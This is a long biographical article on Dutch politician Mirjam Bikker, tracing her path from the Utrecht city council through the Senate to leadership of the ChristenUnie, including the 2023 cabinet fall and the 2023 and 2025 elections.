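# Mirjam Bikker: from the Utrecht city council to leader of the ChristenUnie

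## Education and seven years on the Utrecht city council

Mirjam Bikker (born 8 September 1982) is a Dutch politician who has led the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, since January 2023. She trained as a lawyer and began her political career on the Utrecht city council, where she served from 2006 to 2013. She later sat in the Senate, the part-time upper chamber of the Dutch parliament, and has been a member of the House of Representatives, the directly elected lower chamber, since March 2021. In her official House profile, *Mirjam Bikker*, she describes her motive: "I fight injustice and the systems that harm people."

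She still led the party on 28 November 2026, when its members met for a congress in Ede. According to Drimble's *Mirjam Bikker roept VVD op verantwoordelijkheid te nemen* (2026), she called on the VVD, a right-wing liberal party in the government, to take responsibility and said the future of the country was no poker table. The VVD had voted against its own minister's tax plan.

### The party and its offices

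The party's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2010*, dates the ChristenUnie to 22 January 2000, when two orthodox Protestant parties, the GPV and the RPF, decided to form a union. The ChristenUnie bases its politics on the Bible, and its positions do not fit neatly on the left-right spectrum. It opposes abortion, euthanasia, prostitution and the Dutch toleration of soft drugs, but it also wants more development aid, a green environmental policy and a welcome for refugees. It has three of the 150 seats in the House. In *Met God midden in de politiek*, a book about the party, the journalist Van der List (2025) recalls how much influence it had with five seats in Mark Rutte's coalition governments, and how much of that influence it lost in opposition.

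A party of this size can matter because of the way the Dutch vote. A voter picks one name from one party's list, and the vote counts first for the list. Officials divide the total number of votes by the number of seats to get the quota, and each list wins one seat for every full quota of votes. A further calculation distributes the remaining seats. In the House, the quota is about two thirds of one per cent of the vote. For Utrecht's 45-seat council, the Centraal stembureau Utrecht's *Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau* (2026) puts the quota at 3,948 votes in the March 2026 election. Seats go mostly to the candidates at the top of each list. Those lower down often stand only to bring in votes from their friends, church or club.

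Because a party needs only a small share of the vote to win a seat, many parties get in and none comes near a majority, so several have to govern together. Even a coalition can lack a majority. In October 2026 the cabinet needed opposition votes to pass its tax plan, and Bikker went on a talk show to explain how she decides whether to help, as Drimble's *Zoontje Mirjam Bikker Bikker spiegel voor bij politieke keuzes* (2026) reports. Cities are governed similarly, with the parties in a council's coalition supplying the aldermen, who run the city together with the mayor. ChristenUnie Utrecht, the local branch, has had an alderman in recent years with only two council seats.

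Bikker succeeded Gert-Jan Segers as both party leader and parliamentary leader in January 2023, according to NL Times' *Coalition party ChristenUnie gets new leader after surprise resignation* (2023). The party leader is the ChristenUnie's main political figure, while the parliamentary leader chairs its group in the House; the party's senators have their own parliamentary leader. In July 2023, the national board of the ChristenUnie (2023) unanimously chose Bikker as lead candidate, the person who stands first on the party's list at a particular election.

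The party chair, by contrast, runs the organisation and its board. When Van der List visited a congress in Apeldoorn, Bikker gave a combative speech, while Ankie van Tatenhove, then the chair, explained to him why the members pray and sing together. A local branch has most of these offices too, and in Utrecht Bikker was both lead candidate and leader of the council group.

### From Nunspeet to the top of the list

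Most of the account of Bikker's youth and first campaign comes from her own recollections in two interviews. She gave one in December 2022 to Reijnoudt (2023) for *Vrouw en werk*, a book of conversations with Christian women about their working lives, and the other to Van der List. By then she was a national politician recalling events from at least sixteen years earlier.

Bikker grew up in Moordrecht and Nunspeet. As a small girl she read the newspaper, to her parents' surprise, and at primary school she already followed politics in The Hague, though she wanted to become a teacher or a nurse. In Nunspeet, where she spent her teens, she joined the youth council. At seventeen she travelled to Ede for the ChristenUnie's founding congress, got off at the wrong station and arrived late, but in time for the singing. She recalled to Van der List the joy that Christians from long-divided churches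 had found each other.

Bikker considered medicine and journalism before choosing law. She was still unsure what she wanted to do, and law gave her a broad foundation while leaving journalism open. She also thought she might become a judge in children's cases. At Utrecht University she specialised in constitutional and administrative law, which covers the institutions of the state and the decisions of public bodies, such as permits. She chaired the Utrecht branch of C.S.F.R., a Reformed student society.

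Bikker entered politics through a student job. The ChristenUnie then had only one councillor in Utrecht, Wim Rietkerk, and always had a few students working to support him. Bikker answered a vacancy for one of these jobs. She had been there for about a year when the council election of March 2006 was approaching, and she thought that having her name somewhere on the list might bring in another two hundred votes (about a twentieth of a seat at the 2026 quota).

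The party wanted her in first place. She told Reijnoudt that even at the second conversation she had not understood what they had in mind for her, and that the request really surprised her. She told Van der List that an unexpected phone call had startled her so much that she got on the wrong bus. The two accounts are broadly compatible, and in both she had not sought the position.

The choice seemed odd because Bikker was in her early twenties and Rietkerk, who had taught her the work, already held the seat. He was a retired pastor and directed the Dutch branch of L'Abri, a network of Christian study centres. Bikker says she talked with him for a long time because she did not want to push anyone aside. He was sure that she would lead the list and that she would be surprised, and he took second place.

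They narrowly won two seats, which she recalls they experienced as a miracle. So Rietkerk kept his place, and Bikker joined the council on 16 March 2006, aged 23. The party then entered the city's executive, by her account for the first time.

It is hard to say how much of this was her doing, since the ChristenUnie did well almost everywhere that spring. At the congress of the ChristenUnie (2006) in April, party chair Peter Blokhuis said that the party's council seats had risen strongly and that in many towns these gains had led to a place in the executive.

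Unusually for a politician, Bikker had hardly any career before politics, and she spent her twenties working for the ChristenUnie at the city, provincial and national levels. Being a councillor in the Netherlands is a part-time office, and most councillors earn their living elsewhere. Gemeente Utrecht's *Overzicht van functies* (2010), the city's register of councillors' other positions, lists a taxi driver, a senior purser at KLM and a man who sold buses. It lists Bikker as a policy adviser to the ChristenUnie's group in the House. She had also advised the party's group in the provincial council of Utrecht. A Socialist councillor likewise worked for her own party's group in The Hague, but Bikker's job followed directly on a student job with the ChristenUnie.

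### Seven years on the council

Bikker led the council group and stayed on after the election of 3 March 2010. The candidate list that the ChristenUnie (2010) drew up for its congress that April still describes her as group leader in Utrecht. She had two children in these years and took maternity leave. She told Reijnoudt that this arrangement had existed for politicians only since October 2006, and that she was the second councillor in Utrecht to use it. She also said that she learned in the city how to convey a Christian message in a secular setting without immediately quoting the Bible.

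Bikker first received national publicity in April 2007, when she protested against a large poster in the centre of Utrecht showing a woman in a golden bikini. Such attention was unusual for a councillor who had been in office barely a year and belonged to a two-member group.

### Prostitution in Utrecht

The cause most closely tied to her council years is the fight against exploitation in prostitution. Much of the argument in Utrecht was about window prostitution, in which sex workers rent rooms and attract clients from behind the window. This is legal in the Netherlands if the city allows it. Utrecht had windows on boats along the Zandpad, a road beside the river Vecht, and in the Hardebollenstraat in the old centre.

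In the introduction to her interview, Reijnoudt writes that Bikker fought exploitation and human trafficking in the city's prostitution, and in the next sentence that window prostitution eventually came to an end. The dates make it doubtful that Bikker's efforts caused this, although the two sentences are easy to read that way.

Bikker left the council on 24 January 2013. The police and the public prosecutor did not start sending the city their reports on the window operators and their staff until that spring, the mayor and aldermen told the council in Gemeente Utrecht's *Raamprostitutie Utrecht* (2014). The reports contained signs of trafficking, and the city withdrew every permit. It withdrew the last one on 25 July 2013, according to Gemeente Utrecht's *Locatieonderzoek raamprostitutie en ruimtelijke inpassing voorkeursvariant* (2013), a study of possible new sites.

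The mayor and aldermen explained their reasons more fully in a December letter, Gemeente Utrecht's *Stand van zaken raamprostitutie* (2014). There were five operators. The police had found that operators or their employees were involved in trafficking, that the premises had little or no supervision, and that there was disorder and bad conduct. Several cases went to court, and the city had won all of them so far, with one appeal still open.

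Bikker may still have influenced the closure indirectly. In the years before 2013, police and prosecutors put an unusual amount of work into the windows, more than they said they could keep up, and years of pressure from councillors may have contributed to that. But neither of the city's letters connects the closure with Bikker or with any campaign in the council. This is weak evidence against her influence, since officials explaining why they withdrew a permit would have little reason to mention a former councillor. The evidence shows only that she campaigned against abuses that the police later reported, and that others then acted on the reports.

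In December 2013 the council instructed the mayor and aldermen to make window prostitution possible again soon. It also tightened the city's bylaw, raising the minimum age for sex workers from 18 to 21 and setting stricter rules for operators. Police and prosecutors advised the city to have fewer rooms, but the council refused to give the mayor and aldermen the power to reduce the number. On 10 April 2014 the council chose a site close to the old Zandpad, next to a sewage works, for 32 temporary and 162 permanent workplaces.

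The city said it wanted to tackle abuses and make prostitution a normal trade that people could practise voluntarily and safely. Bikker took a different approach in her interview with Reijnoudt, where she spoke of helping people leave prostitution through exit programmes and of combating forced prostitution. She returned to the subject in the House with a bill in 2026.

After the spring of 2014, the windows stayed shut mostly because the city had no one to build new ones. The regional water authority, which had received police reports too, had ended the leases for the boats on the Zandpad. In June the city concluded that the temporary site was not realistic. That summer it invited builders to bid for the permanent one, and none did. The earliest opening date slipped from July 2015 to the spring of 2017. Residents had noticed that the traffic and the break-ins had gone, and those who came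 to the city's meetings did not want the windows back.

In the quotation printed under her name in the contents list of Reijnoudt's book, Bikker recalls praying that she might be an instrument in God's hand and that "this" might stop, and adds that the *tippelzone* has closed. A *tippelzone* is an area where a city permits street prostitution, and Utrecht's was on the Europaweg, well apart from the windows. In April 2014 the mayor and aldermen wrote of the windows in the past tense, but still cited their agreements about the street zone as experience to draw on for the new site. The street zone therefore seems to have outlasted both the windows and Bikker's time on the council, and to have closed between that spring and the book's publication in 2023. However, city officials several times wrote *tippelzone* in their site study when they meant the windows, so Bikker may also have meant the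 windows.

The sex workers lost their workplaces when the site closed in the summer of 2013. The city's planned replacement gives an idea of the scale. It was to have 162 rooms, each of which an operator could let to two people a day in twelve-hour shifts. The mayor and aldermen acknowledged that the women and men had every interest in getting back to work quickly. They had also meant to reserve part of the temporary site for self-employed sex workers or a cooperative, who could have rented directly from the builder instead of through an operator, but this plan fell through when the temporary site did.

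Sex workers had little other legal work to move to within the city. At the end of 2014 Utrecht had five licensed brothels and no licensed escort agency, and it did not allow sex workers to receive clients at home as a business. GroenLinks, a left-wing green party, asked whether the city could permit this until the new windows opened. The mayor and aldermen advised against it. They argued that inspectors would find it harder to check working conditions, that clients would learn where a sex worker lived, that health and social workers would have more trouble reaching sex workers, and that neighbours would suffer.

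Inspectors had acted against home prostitution 24 times in the past year, and in four cases they found someone who used to work on the Zandpad. The city took this as a sign that former window workers had not gone into illegal home work in large numbers. But the four cases include only people inspectors happened to find, and don't show where the rest had gone.

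## Party adviser, senator and member of the House, 2008 to 2022

Bikker was a policy adviser to the ChristenUnie's group in the House from 2008 to 2010, while she was on the Utrecht council, and again from 2013 to 2015, according to Senate president Bruijn's farewell speech to her, *Toespraak van de Voorzitter van de Eerste Kamer, prof.dr. J.A. Bruijn* (2021).

As an adviser, Bikker worked on justice, home affairs and human trafficking. ChristenUnie's *Rapportage Selectiecommissie Kandidatenlijst Eerste Kamerverkiezingen 2015* (2014), a report on the party's choice of Senate candidates, credits her with many years of experience in these subjects, although she had been an adviser for only two spells of about two years each. Advisers' names seldom appear on what they write, but Bikker is known to have helped draft one initiative bill, against abuses in prostitution. She took part in the Senate's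 debate on the bill in March 2021, a week before she left the Senate.

Between the two spells she stayed on the council until January 2013. The party's 2014 summary of her career lists no job outside politics for those years. Its next summary, in ChristenUnie's *Rapportage Selectiecommissie Kandidatenlijst Eerste Kamerverkiezingen 2019* (2018), lists no current job for her besides her Senate seat, while most of the other candidates have one, including a public prosecutor and a pharmacist. Both summaries are only a few lines long, so the party may have left out a smaller job.

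### Nineteenth and thirty-first on the list

Bikker stood for the House in 2010 and 2012 without any real chance of a seat. In 2010 she was 19th on the list and got 297 votes. In 2012 she was 31st and got 298. The ChristenUnie won five seats each time. To overtake those higher on the list, a candidate needs personal votes equal to a quarter of the quota, which in those years meant more than 15,000 votes.

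Such places are not only for bringing in extra votes, as the committee that drew up the 2012 list explained in ChristenUnie's *Rapportage Selectiecommissie Kandidatenlijst Tweede Kamerverkiezingen 2012* (2012). It considered the first eleven places most likely to lead to a seat, either on election day or later, when someone higher up left. It filled places 12 to 50 with a mix of possible future members and *lijstduwers* ("list pushers"), vote-pullers who are well known in their region or nationally.

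The committee added that it made no difference whether a candidate stood 25th or 45th. Bikker's fall from 19th to 31st is therefore poor evidence that the party had lost interest in her. She did not attract many votes, receiving 298, so she was probably among the possible future members. Stieneke van der Graaf, 22nd on the same list, entered the House in 2017.

### A lawyer for the Senate

Bikker's first national office was a seat in the Senate. Members of the provincial councils elect the senators, and here too the order of candidates on a party's list largely decides who gets in.

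For the 2015 election, the selection committee considered sixteen people, interviewed ten and put Bikker third. Two sitting senators, the philosopher Roel Kuiper and the sociologist Peter Ester, ranked above her. The party's senators very much wanted a lawyer in their group, because the Senate's main task is to check bills. Her place also met party members' 2004 call for at least one woman among the first three candidates. The committee had prepared for two, three or four seats, and the party won three, just enough for Bikker to be elected. She took her seat on 9 June 2015, aged 32, as one of the youngest senators.

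A senator has much less work and fewer powers than a member of the House. The ChristenUnie asked its Senate candidates to keep at least two days a week free for the Senate and related party work, while members of the House work full time. Members of the House can also amend the government's bills and introduce their own, whereas senators can only accept or reject a bill as the House passed it.

Senators almost always accept the bills before them. In one term the Senate (*Eerste Kamer*) dealt with 1,010 bills and rejected five. The government withdrew eight more and, in seven cases, introduced a *novelle*, a second bill that repairs the first. That makes twenty cases at most, or about two per cent. Senators have somewhat more influence than these figures reflect, since a minister who fears defeat can make promises during the debate.

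### What she argued there

Bikker spoke in the Senate on education, justice, the rule of law, the media act and the yearly tax plan. She also chaired its committee for education, culture and science, reputedly with some strictness. In a farewell speech, Bruijn described her as someone who kept asking questions in debate and often went to the interruption microphone. Farewell speeches are usually friendly, so his praise is weaker evidence than the passages he quoted from her own speeches.

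Her first speech, on 23 June 2015, was about tougher measures against football hooliganism, including area bans, bans on gathering in a group and a requirement to report to the authorities. Bikker began by saying that city festivals, sports tournaments and New Year celebrations build up a community and that hooligans spoil them. She said she was willing to support strict measures to protect these events.

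She also argued that such measures restrict personal freedom, so she wanted a thorough justification whenever the authorities used them. Bikker thus accepted the measures but tried to limit their use, which is about as far as a senator can go without voting against the whole bill. Someone concerned mainly with public order could object that a mayor facing a riot has little time for thorough justifications, while a civil libertarian could object that a ban restricts freedom however well it is argued.

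In 2019 Bikker spoke for the first time as group leader in the general political debate, the annual debate on the government's overall plans. She argued that meeting legal and treaty standards was only part of the challenge, and that people first had to trust the government and its measures had to be clear and bearable for citizens and businesses. She asked how the government would keep the problem and the solution "a shared matter".

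Bikker was concerned with how to reach the standards and had not asked the government to drop them. A treaty binds the state whether or not people like the measures, and a government that waits for everyone's support may miss its targets. Her argument fits her interest in whether a law can work in practice, which the party's selection committee had also noticed and traced to her years on the Utrecht council.

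Her fullest statement about the Senate is in her resignation letter, from which Bruijn read. She wrote that parliament's work "in the lee", sheltered from daily politics, is valuable if there is real room for reflection and for sound checks on legislation. In her view, senators should test whether a bill is lawful, will achieve its purpose and can be carried out. The Senate would then rarely attract attention but would always be a "beacon of careful scrutiny".

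The Senate is also a political body. A cabinet without a majority there has to win over opposition senators, who can ask for something in return. The ChristenUnie knew this when it chose its candidates. In 2014 it praised Kuiper for coping well with the Senate's larger political role in recent years, and in 2018 it wanted a group that could handle the balance of power in The Hague. Some senators also work in daily politics before or after their time in the Senate. When Bikker left, eight of the Senate's fifteen groups had at least one former member of the House, and two other senators were moving to the House with her.

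### Leave, and leadership of the group

Bikker's time in the Senate has one gap of exactly sixteen weeks, from 1 September to 22 December 2016. Bruijn attributed it to maternity leave, and Bikker told Reijnoudt that she had used the leave scheme in both the Senate and Utrecht. Her replacement was almost certainly Herman Sietsma, a former director of the province of Utrecht who had stood fourth on the 2015 list. According to the party's 2018 report, he had filled in for a senator on maternity leave, and Bikker was the only woman in the party's three-member Senate group.

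Kuiper did not stand again in 2019. The selection committee proposed Bikker as lead candidate and wrote that she had gained authority as a senator in a relatively short time. As in Utrecht thirteen years earlier, she was chosen ahead of people with longer careers. Ester, a senator since 2011, was second, and Tineke Huizinga, a former minister, was third. Bikker became parliamentary leader in the Senate on 11 June 2019.

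### Third on the list in 2021

In 2020 the ChristenUnie sought candidates for the next House election, and 141 members applied. Bikker did not apply, but the selection committee, chaired by Kuiper, approached her and proposed her for third place, behind Gert-Jan Segers and Carola Schouten, the agriculture minister. This was a safe place for a party with five seats.

ChristenUnie's campaign magazine, *Verkiezingsspecial* (2021), said that she was moving to the House "with full conviction". But nearly two years later, she told Reijnoudt that she had put off the decision for quite a while because she knew how demanding the job was, and that for a long time she had said she did not need it. She made the decision together with her husband.

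Bikker said she changed her mind through thinking, talking, praying and reading. One book she read was by the American pastor Tim Keller, about Jonah, the biblical prophet who at first runs away from the task God gives him. She came to see the candidacy as a calling, though she used the word somewhat reluctantly. She said she had heard no voice and received no note from heaven, but over the years people had crossed her path and said particular things to her, and her time as a councillor and senator seemed to lead up to it.

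The interview is a better guide than the magazine to how she decided, because a party has no reason to publicise a candidate's doubts in the month before an election. The two accounts do not contradict each other, since someone can hesitate for months and then go with conviction.

In the election of 17 March 2021, the party again won five seats. Bikker received 8,519 personal votes, about half of what she would have needed to win a seat on those votes alone, so she owed her seat to her place on the list. She entered the House on 31 March. That November, while the parties were still negotiating a new cabinet, the newspaper *Trouw* mentioned her as a possible minister, but she stayed in the House.

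### Health and justice

The group had five members, so each had to cover several ministries, and Bikker took health and justice. She prepared for debates on Mondays. On Tuesdays the group opened its meeting with prayer and a Bible reading, then went through one another's contributions. Question time and the votes followed in the afternoon. One week in December 2022 there were two hundred votes, and members had to be present and know how to vote on each one. Debates could fill Wednesday and Thursday, and on Fridays she went on working visits.

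In her work on justice, Bikker saw a good deal of crime and exploitation. She wanted better care for prisoners and linked this to her belief in grace, which for her means there is always a second chance. She took a stricter line on things that can lead to addiction, and by the end of 2022 she could point to a ban on laughing gas and a forthcoming measure on gambling advertisements.

Laughing gas, or nitrous oxide, is an anaesthetic that is also used to whip cream. Some people inhale it from balloons for a brief high. The government announced in December 2019 that it wanted to ban this use. The state secretary responsible, Paul Blokhuis, was a member of the ChristenUnie, and Bikker was still in the Senate. On 1 January 2023 the gas came under the Opium Act, the main Dutch drugs law, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and food.

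The plan was therefore older than her seat in the House, and the government had to carry it out. A member can press the government to keep to such a plan and look for a majority that wants the same. Bikker described her part in line with this, telling Reijnoudt a few weeks before the ban began how glad she was that it had succeeded and how wonderful it was to achieve something like this with colleagues from other parties.

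### Whether the law should set a norm

The ban reflects Bikker's general view that the government should promote what is good in society, partly by making rules. With drugs, she said, politicians can prevent a lot of misery by setting a norm and saying that "we're simply not going to use this junk". In her view, a law is only letters, but it means a great deal to people, and politicians who allow drug use are implicitly telling people that it is all right.

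Bikker rejected the usual liberal argument that using drugs is a person's own choice. She said it rests on a view of human beings that does not fit many of the young people concerned, who do not rationally weigh up the risks before they start. Some, she said, go on to use more, become addicted and suffer badly, while crime in the country grows.

A liberal has good answers to this. If the problem is that young people do not think ahead, an age limit could address it, and the argument gives little reason to forbid an adult who has thought about it. The point about crime can also work against her, because a ban on legal sales leaves the remaining buyers with only illegal sellers. And the state can discourage something without banning it, as it does with tobacco.

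Bikker could reply that an age limit also sends a message, namely that the drug is something for a sixteen-year-old to look forward to at eighteen. Her case depends on whether people, especially young people, take their idea of what is normal from the law. If they do, a ban can reduce use even where the police rarely enforce it. But if they take it mainly from their friends, a ban will reduce use much less, and those who keep using the drug will also risk punishment. Bikker told Reijnoudt that setting a norm sometimes prevents misery and sometimes doesn't.

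## Succeeding Segers and leading the list in 2023 and 2025

Bikker gave Reijnoudt that interview in December 2022. A few weeks later she was leading the party.

### The handover of January 2023

On 13 January 2023, Gert-Jan Segers told party members by letter that he was stepping down after ten years in the House, seven of them as party leader. He called politics in The Hague "a greedy profession" and wanted more time for his family, according to NL Times' *Gert-Jan Segers steps down as ChristenUnie leader, MP* (2023). He added that he had stood again in 2021 only because he knew there was a capable successor on the list.

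He may have had other reasons. DutchNews.nl's *ChristenUnie chief Gert-Jan Segers is quitting as MP and party leader* (2023) mentions his unease about the cabinet's harder line on refugees. In his farewell letter to the House, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van de heer Segers*, he wrote that he would not miss a politics that portrays a careful compromise as treason. Wynia's Week's *Vertrek Gert-Jan Segers is een signaal van de zwakte van het kabinet*, an opinion piece, suggests that tactics may also have played a part. Arie Slob had made way for Segers just as suddenly in 2015, when the cabinet might have fallen early and the party needed a leader in place. Segers gave no such reason, but his departure also gave his successor time to prepare, as Bikker had almost six months to become known before the cabinet fell.

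The succession was settled by the day of the announcement. The party chair said at once that she was happy to have a successor ready, and the formal vote followed on Tuesday 17 January. NL Times wrote that "ChristenUnie members" elected Bikker, almost certainly meaning the party's members of the House. A group in the House elects its own parliamentary leader, and the party could hardly have organised a vote among thousands of people in four days. Ordinary members first voted on Bikker's leadership when they voted on the next list of candidates.

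Bikker was the first woman to lead the party. Nijenhuis (2023), in *The new Dutch ChristianUnion leader is a “pilgrim on the plush”*, thought this would have been unlikely twenty years earlier. The party's history supports his view, since its two predecessors were highly critical of women's emancipation (Bouwman, 2026, *Geluk bij een ongeluk*). Bikker said she had never set her mind on the leadership, because politicians are all "pilgrims on the plush", temporary occupants of the seats of power.

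Bikker said her main goal was to bring hope. In an open letter, she criticised self-centred choices and boundless growth. She also assured the other coalition parties that they need not worry about stability under her leadership.

### A party divided over asylum

The coalition consisted of the VVD, the progressive-liberal D66, the Christian Democratic CDA and the ChristenUnie, by far the smallest member. It needed the ChristenUnie's five seats for its majority. The party had won five seats at each of the last four elections and had governed with the same three partners since 2017. Segers compared the compromises this required to "swallowing melons", according to DutchNews.nl's *We’re not against labour migration, but the balance has skewed* (2023).

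The hardest of these compromises was the asylum deal of August 2022. That summer the reception centre at Ter Apel, in the north, ran out of beds, and at one point 700 people slept outside. A three-month-old baby died. The deal included more emergency places, a legal duty for every municipality to take in asylum seekers, and 37,500 extra temporary homes, a third of them for refugees. In return, refugees with a residence permit would have to wait for housing before their families could join them. That restriction was to expire by the end of 2023, with a review in July.

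Some members found this intolerable and wrote a letter calling the decisions morally bankrupt. They forced the party to hold an extraordinary congress, which about 400 people attended in Ede on 1 October 2022. Plieger (2022) recorded the debate in *Verslag buitengewoon congres*. One member, Antonie Fountain, argued that postponing a human right violates it. Don Ceder, the group's spokesman on asylum, replied that the families would still come and that the deal on balance improved the reception of refugees, although he doubted whether the delay was legal. Anil Kumar, from The Hague, asked how the party would prevent this compromise from becoming the starting point for the next one.

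Bikker belonged to the group that had accepted the deal, but she took no recorded part in that debate. She had led a session on health care beforehand. Segers, Ceder and Carola Schouten, by then deputy prime minister, defended the deal.

Two later events limited her options. At the next congress, on 26 November, Segers promised that the party would not negotiate about measures meant to make life hard for refugees, as the minutes of the ChristenUnie (2022) show. In February 2023, a month after Bikker took over, the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that the delay in family reunification broke Dutch and European law. The measure had already badly hurt the party's standing among its own members.

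### The fall of the cabinet

Prime Minister Mark Rutte had promised VVD members that he would substantially reduce the number of asylum seekers. *Conflicting stances on refugees left Rutte with no way out* (Darroch, 2023) traces the crisis to this promise. The government's estimate of 70,000 arrivals in 2023 had alarmed the VVD, and the much lower figures that spring did little to reassure the party.

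The VVD now proposed two classes of refugee. People fleeing personal persecution would keep their full rights, while people fleeing war would get fewer, with a cap on the number of relatives who could join them. D66 and the ChristenUnie refused. In the first week of July Rutte reportedly threatened to take the VVD out of the cabinet unless the parties reached a deal, a threat he later denied making. Darroch reports that on Thursday Bikker hinted that there were limits to what the other parties could demand of hers. On Friday 7 July Rutte offered to apply the restriction only as an emergency brake, when numbers rose too high. The two parties rejected that too, and Rutte resigned on behalf of the whole cabinet.

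Bikker did not conduct most of these talks herself. Rijksoverheid's *Aanbieding stukken bewindspersonenoverleggen migratie* (2023) calls them meetings of ministers, and she was not a minister. Segers had explained at the 2022 congress that a group in the House takes part from a distance. It hears the proposals, decides whether it can accept them, and if not, sends its ministers back for another round. Bikker's power lay in that last step. The coalition had no majority without her group, so her refusal counted as much as that of a party five times the size.

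She defended the refusal in an interview with the newspaper *Nederlands Dagblad*. According to CNE.news' *Dutch cabinet falls as Christian Union does not want to compromise* (2023), she said that "principles are not for sale" and that the party had been ready to compromise on other measures but had told Rutte all along that children under eighteen belong with their parents.

Critics could object that the party had already given up part of this principle a year earlier, when it agreed to make families wait. Bikker could answer that the delay was temporary, whereas a cap would keep some families apart permanently. It is harder to justify rejecting the emergency brake, which might never have come into force. But accepting it would have meant accepting the rule behind it, which was exactly what Kumar had warned about.

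Whether Bikker brought down the cabinet depends on which step one considers avoidable. The VVD chose the subject and the deadline, and D66 also resisted. Darroch mainly blames Rutte, who could not reconcile his party with his cabinet. He also thought the ChristenUnie, with its small but loyal following, had the least to lose at the polls.

### The election of November 2023

On 12 July, five days after the resignation, the national board nominated Bikker as lead candidate. The party's rules require the board to present the whole list at once, but it wanted to settle first place early so that the campaign could begin. In ChristenUnie's *Voorstel vaststelling kandidatenlijst Tweede Kamer* (2023), the board praised her style as friendly but firm and asked the congress of 30 September to adopt the list. Cora Otter-van den Bosch was eighth on the list. She was apparently the Ede councillor who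 had helped force the extraordinary congress a year before.

Bikker's speech that day, published as *Speech Mirjam Bikker op het partijcongres van 30 september 2023*, was about what she called caring communities. She wanted better care for the elderly and enough money for households to get through the month. Her group had also proposed 400 million euros for public transport, on the grounds that losing a bus service harms a village in other ways too. She called the legalisation of online gambling a fiasco and asked the parties that had voted for it to stop it. She rejected any law allowing assisted suicide for people who feel their life is complete. She defended Article 23 of the constitution, which protects the freedom to found religious schools and gives them the same public funding as state schools.

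Bikker did not mention asylum. Her only comments on the cabinet's fall were that the party does not give way to deadlines the VVD has invented, and that it stands beside those who need it most. She had just refused to yield on asylum but evidently did not want to campaign on it, perhaps because her own voters disagreed about it.

Bikker also made fun of the race to become prime minister. She said that no two parties would govern alone and that this had last happened in 1994. In fact, the VVD and the Labour Party had governed together from 2012 to 2017, but her point was that small parties matter after an election because the large ones need partners.

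In the election of 22 November 2023, the ChristenUnie fell from five seats to three. The Electoral Council counted about 212,500 votes for the party, down from some 351,000 in 2021. A full seat required about 69,600 votes, so the party had enough for three seats, with some 4,000 votes left over. The remaining seats go one at a time to whichever party would then have the most votes per seat. Under this method, the party needed about 50,000 more votes for a fourth seat and would still have won its third with about 15,000 fewer.

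Bikker received 158,057 votes, three quarters of the party's total. This is weak evidence of her popularity, because many Dutch voters who simply want to support a party vote for the first name on its list.

### The party's own explanation

The party investigated the loss with a survey, regional meetings and focus groups. Its chair, Ankie van Tatenhove, presented the findings to the congress of 16 March 2024, and the minutes of the ChristenUnie (2024) summarise them. The party's voice had become less distinct in government, above all in Rutte's last cabinet, and voters had come to see it as part of the problem. Some members felt estranged by its positions on climate and on gay and transgender people, as if it were becoming more progressive. Christians no longer automatically vote for a Christian party, and many members had voted tactically for larger parties, often on the right.

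Van Tatenhove did not mention Bikker's leadership as a cause. But a party chair was unlikely to criticise the leader who was about to speak from the same stage, so her silence is weak evidence that it played no part. The findings suggest why the stand of July 2023 did not help the party at the election. The members who rebelled over asylum wanted the party to be more generous to refugees, while many of the voters who left it moved to the right.

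Bikker took the defeat calmly. In *Mirjam Bikker (CU) mist de macht niet*, she told the broadcaster EO that the party had its feet firmly on the ground again, and she joked that she felt no need to be in the new cabinet's group chat.

### The election of October 2025

That cabinet, in which Geert Wilders's far-right PVV was the largest party, fell in June 2025 when Wilders withdrew. At the congress of 14 June, Bikker introduced herself as "a grateful lead candidate" and thanked the members for their trust. The same congress appointed the committee to choose the other candidates, according to ChristenUnie's *Verslag werkzaamheden selectiecommissie Tweede Kamerverkiezingen 2025* (2025). She therefore had first place before the selection of the other candidates began.

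Her speech, *Congrestoespraak Mirjam Bikker* (2025), was darker than the one in 2023. She blamed twenty years of populist marketing for the state of the country and compared its quick promises to scrolling on a phone or putting ten euros on a gambling site, saying they give a brief feeling of control but make nothing better. She had visited Ukraine the month before and seen fresh graves in every village. She said more money for defence was like an insurance premium that rises with the danger. She also spoke about housing, telling of a young mother who had to sleep in a car with her newborn.

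This time she did speak about asylum. She said that people who are not safe in their own country should find a bed in the Netherlands and a quick, fair procedure, but that asylum seekers who cause trouble must go back. She argued that only a clear policy leaves room for mercy. She kept her 2023 position but now put it in terms that a voter worried about migration could accept.

The manifesto was specific, as the summary in the members' magazine of the ChristenUnie (2025) shows. Among its promises were:

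- 100,000 new homes a year, at least two thirds of them affordable on a typical income;
- 3.5 per cent of national income for defence and 0.7 per cent for the world's poorest;
- 4,500 euros a year for every child, in place of two existing benefits;
- a tax credit that would leave the first 30,000 euros of earnings untaxed and replace the complicated system of allowances;
- a period of military or community service for all young people;
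- a halt to euthanasia for psychiatric suffering in people under thirty until better care is available.

In the first week of the campaign Bikker visited the sheep market in Oldebroek with Elbert Smelt, a singer who had been at school with her and stood 47th on the list to attract votes. Later she debated before more than two hundred students in a Rotterdam church. Erasmus Magazine's *Students fill pews for election debate with Mirjam Bikker* reports that she was the only national lead candidate there and that students queued for selfies. Support for the ChristenUnie in the room rose from 30 to 36 per cent during the evening, while support for the CDA fell from 21 to 15. The audience was not typical, because the hosts belonged to C.S.F.R., her old student society. But the poll does show that she could most easily find votes among Christians who were also considering another Christian party.

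On 29 October the ChristenUnie again won three seats, with about 201,400 votes. Bouwman calls its 1.9 per cent share of the vote the worst result for the party and its predecessors since 1986. Bikker's personal vote barely changed, at 157,021.

The party only narrowly kept its three seats. A full seat now required about 70,500 votes, so the party was some 10,000 votes short of three full seats and won its third when the remaining seats were distributed. With 3,000 fewer votes it would have lost that seat, and it would have needed about 65,000 more to win a fourth.

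### Outside the new cabinet

After a Dutch election, a scout first asks each party leader which coalitions are possible. Bikker met the scout, Wouter Koolmees, on 6 November. According to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag gesprek mevrouw M.H. Bikker met verkenner W. Koolmees* (2025), she said that the ChristenUnie should be modest with three seats. It would contribute constructively from the House, but it would not join a minority cabinet or sign an agreement to support one from outside. It also would not support a cabinet that included either of two far-right parties, the PVV and Forum voor Democratie, because of their conduct towards the democratic rule of law.

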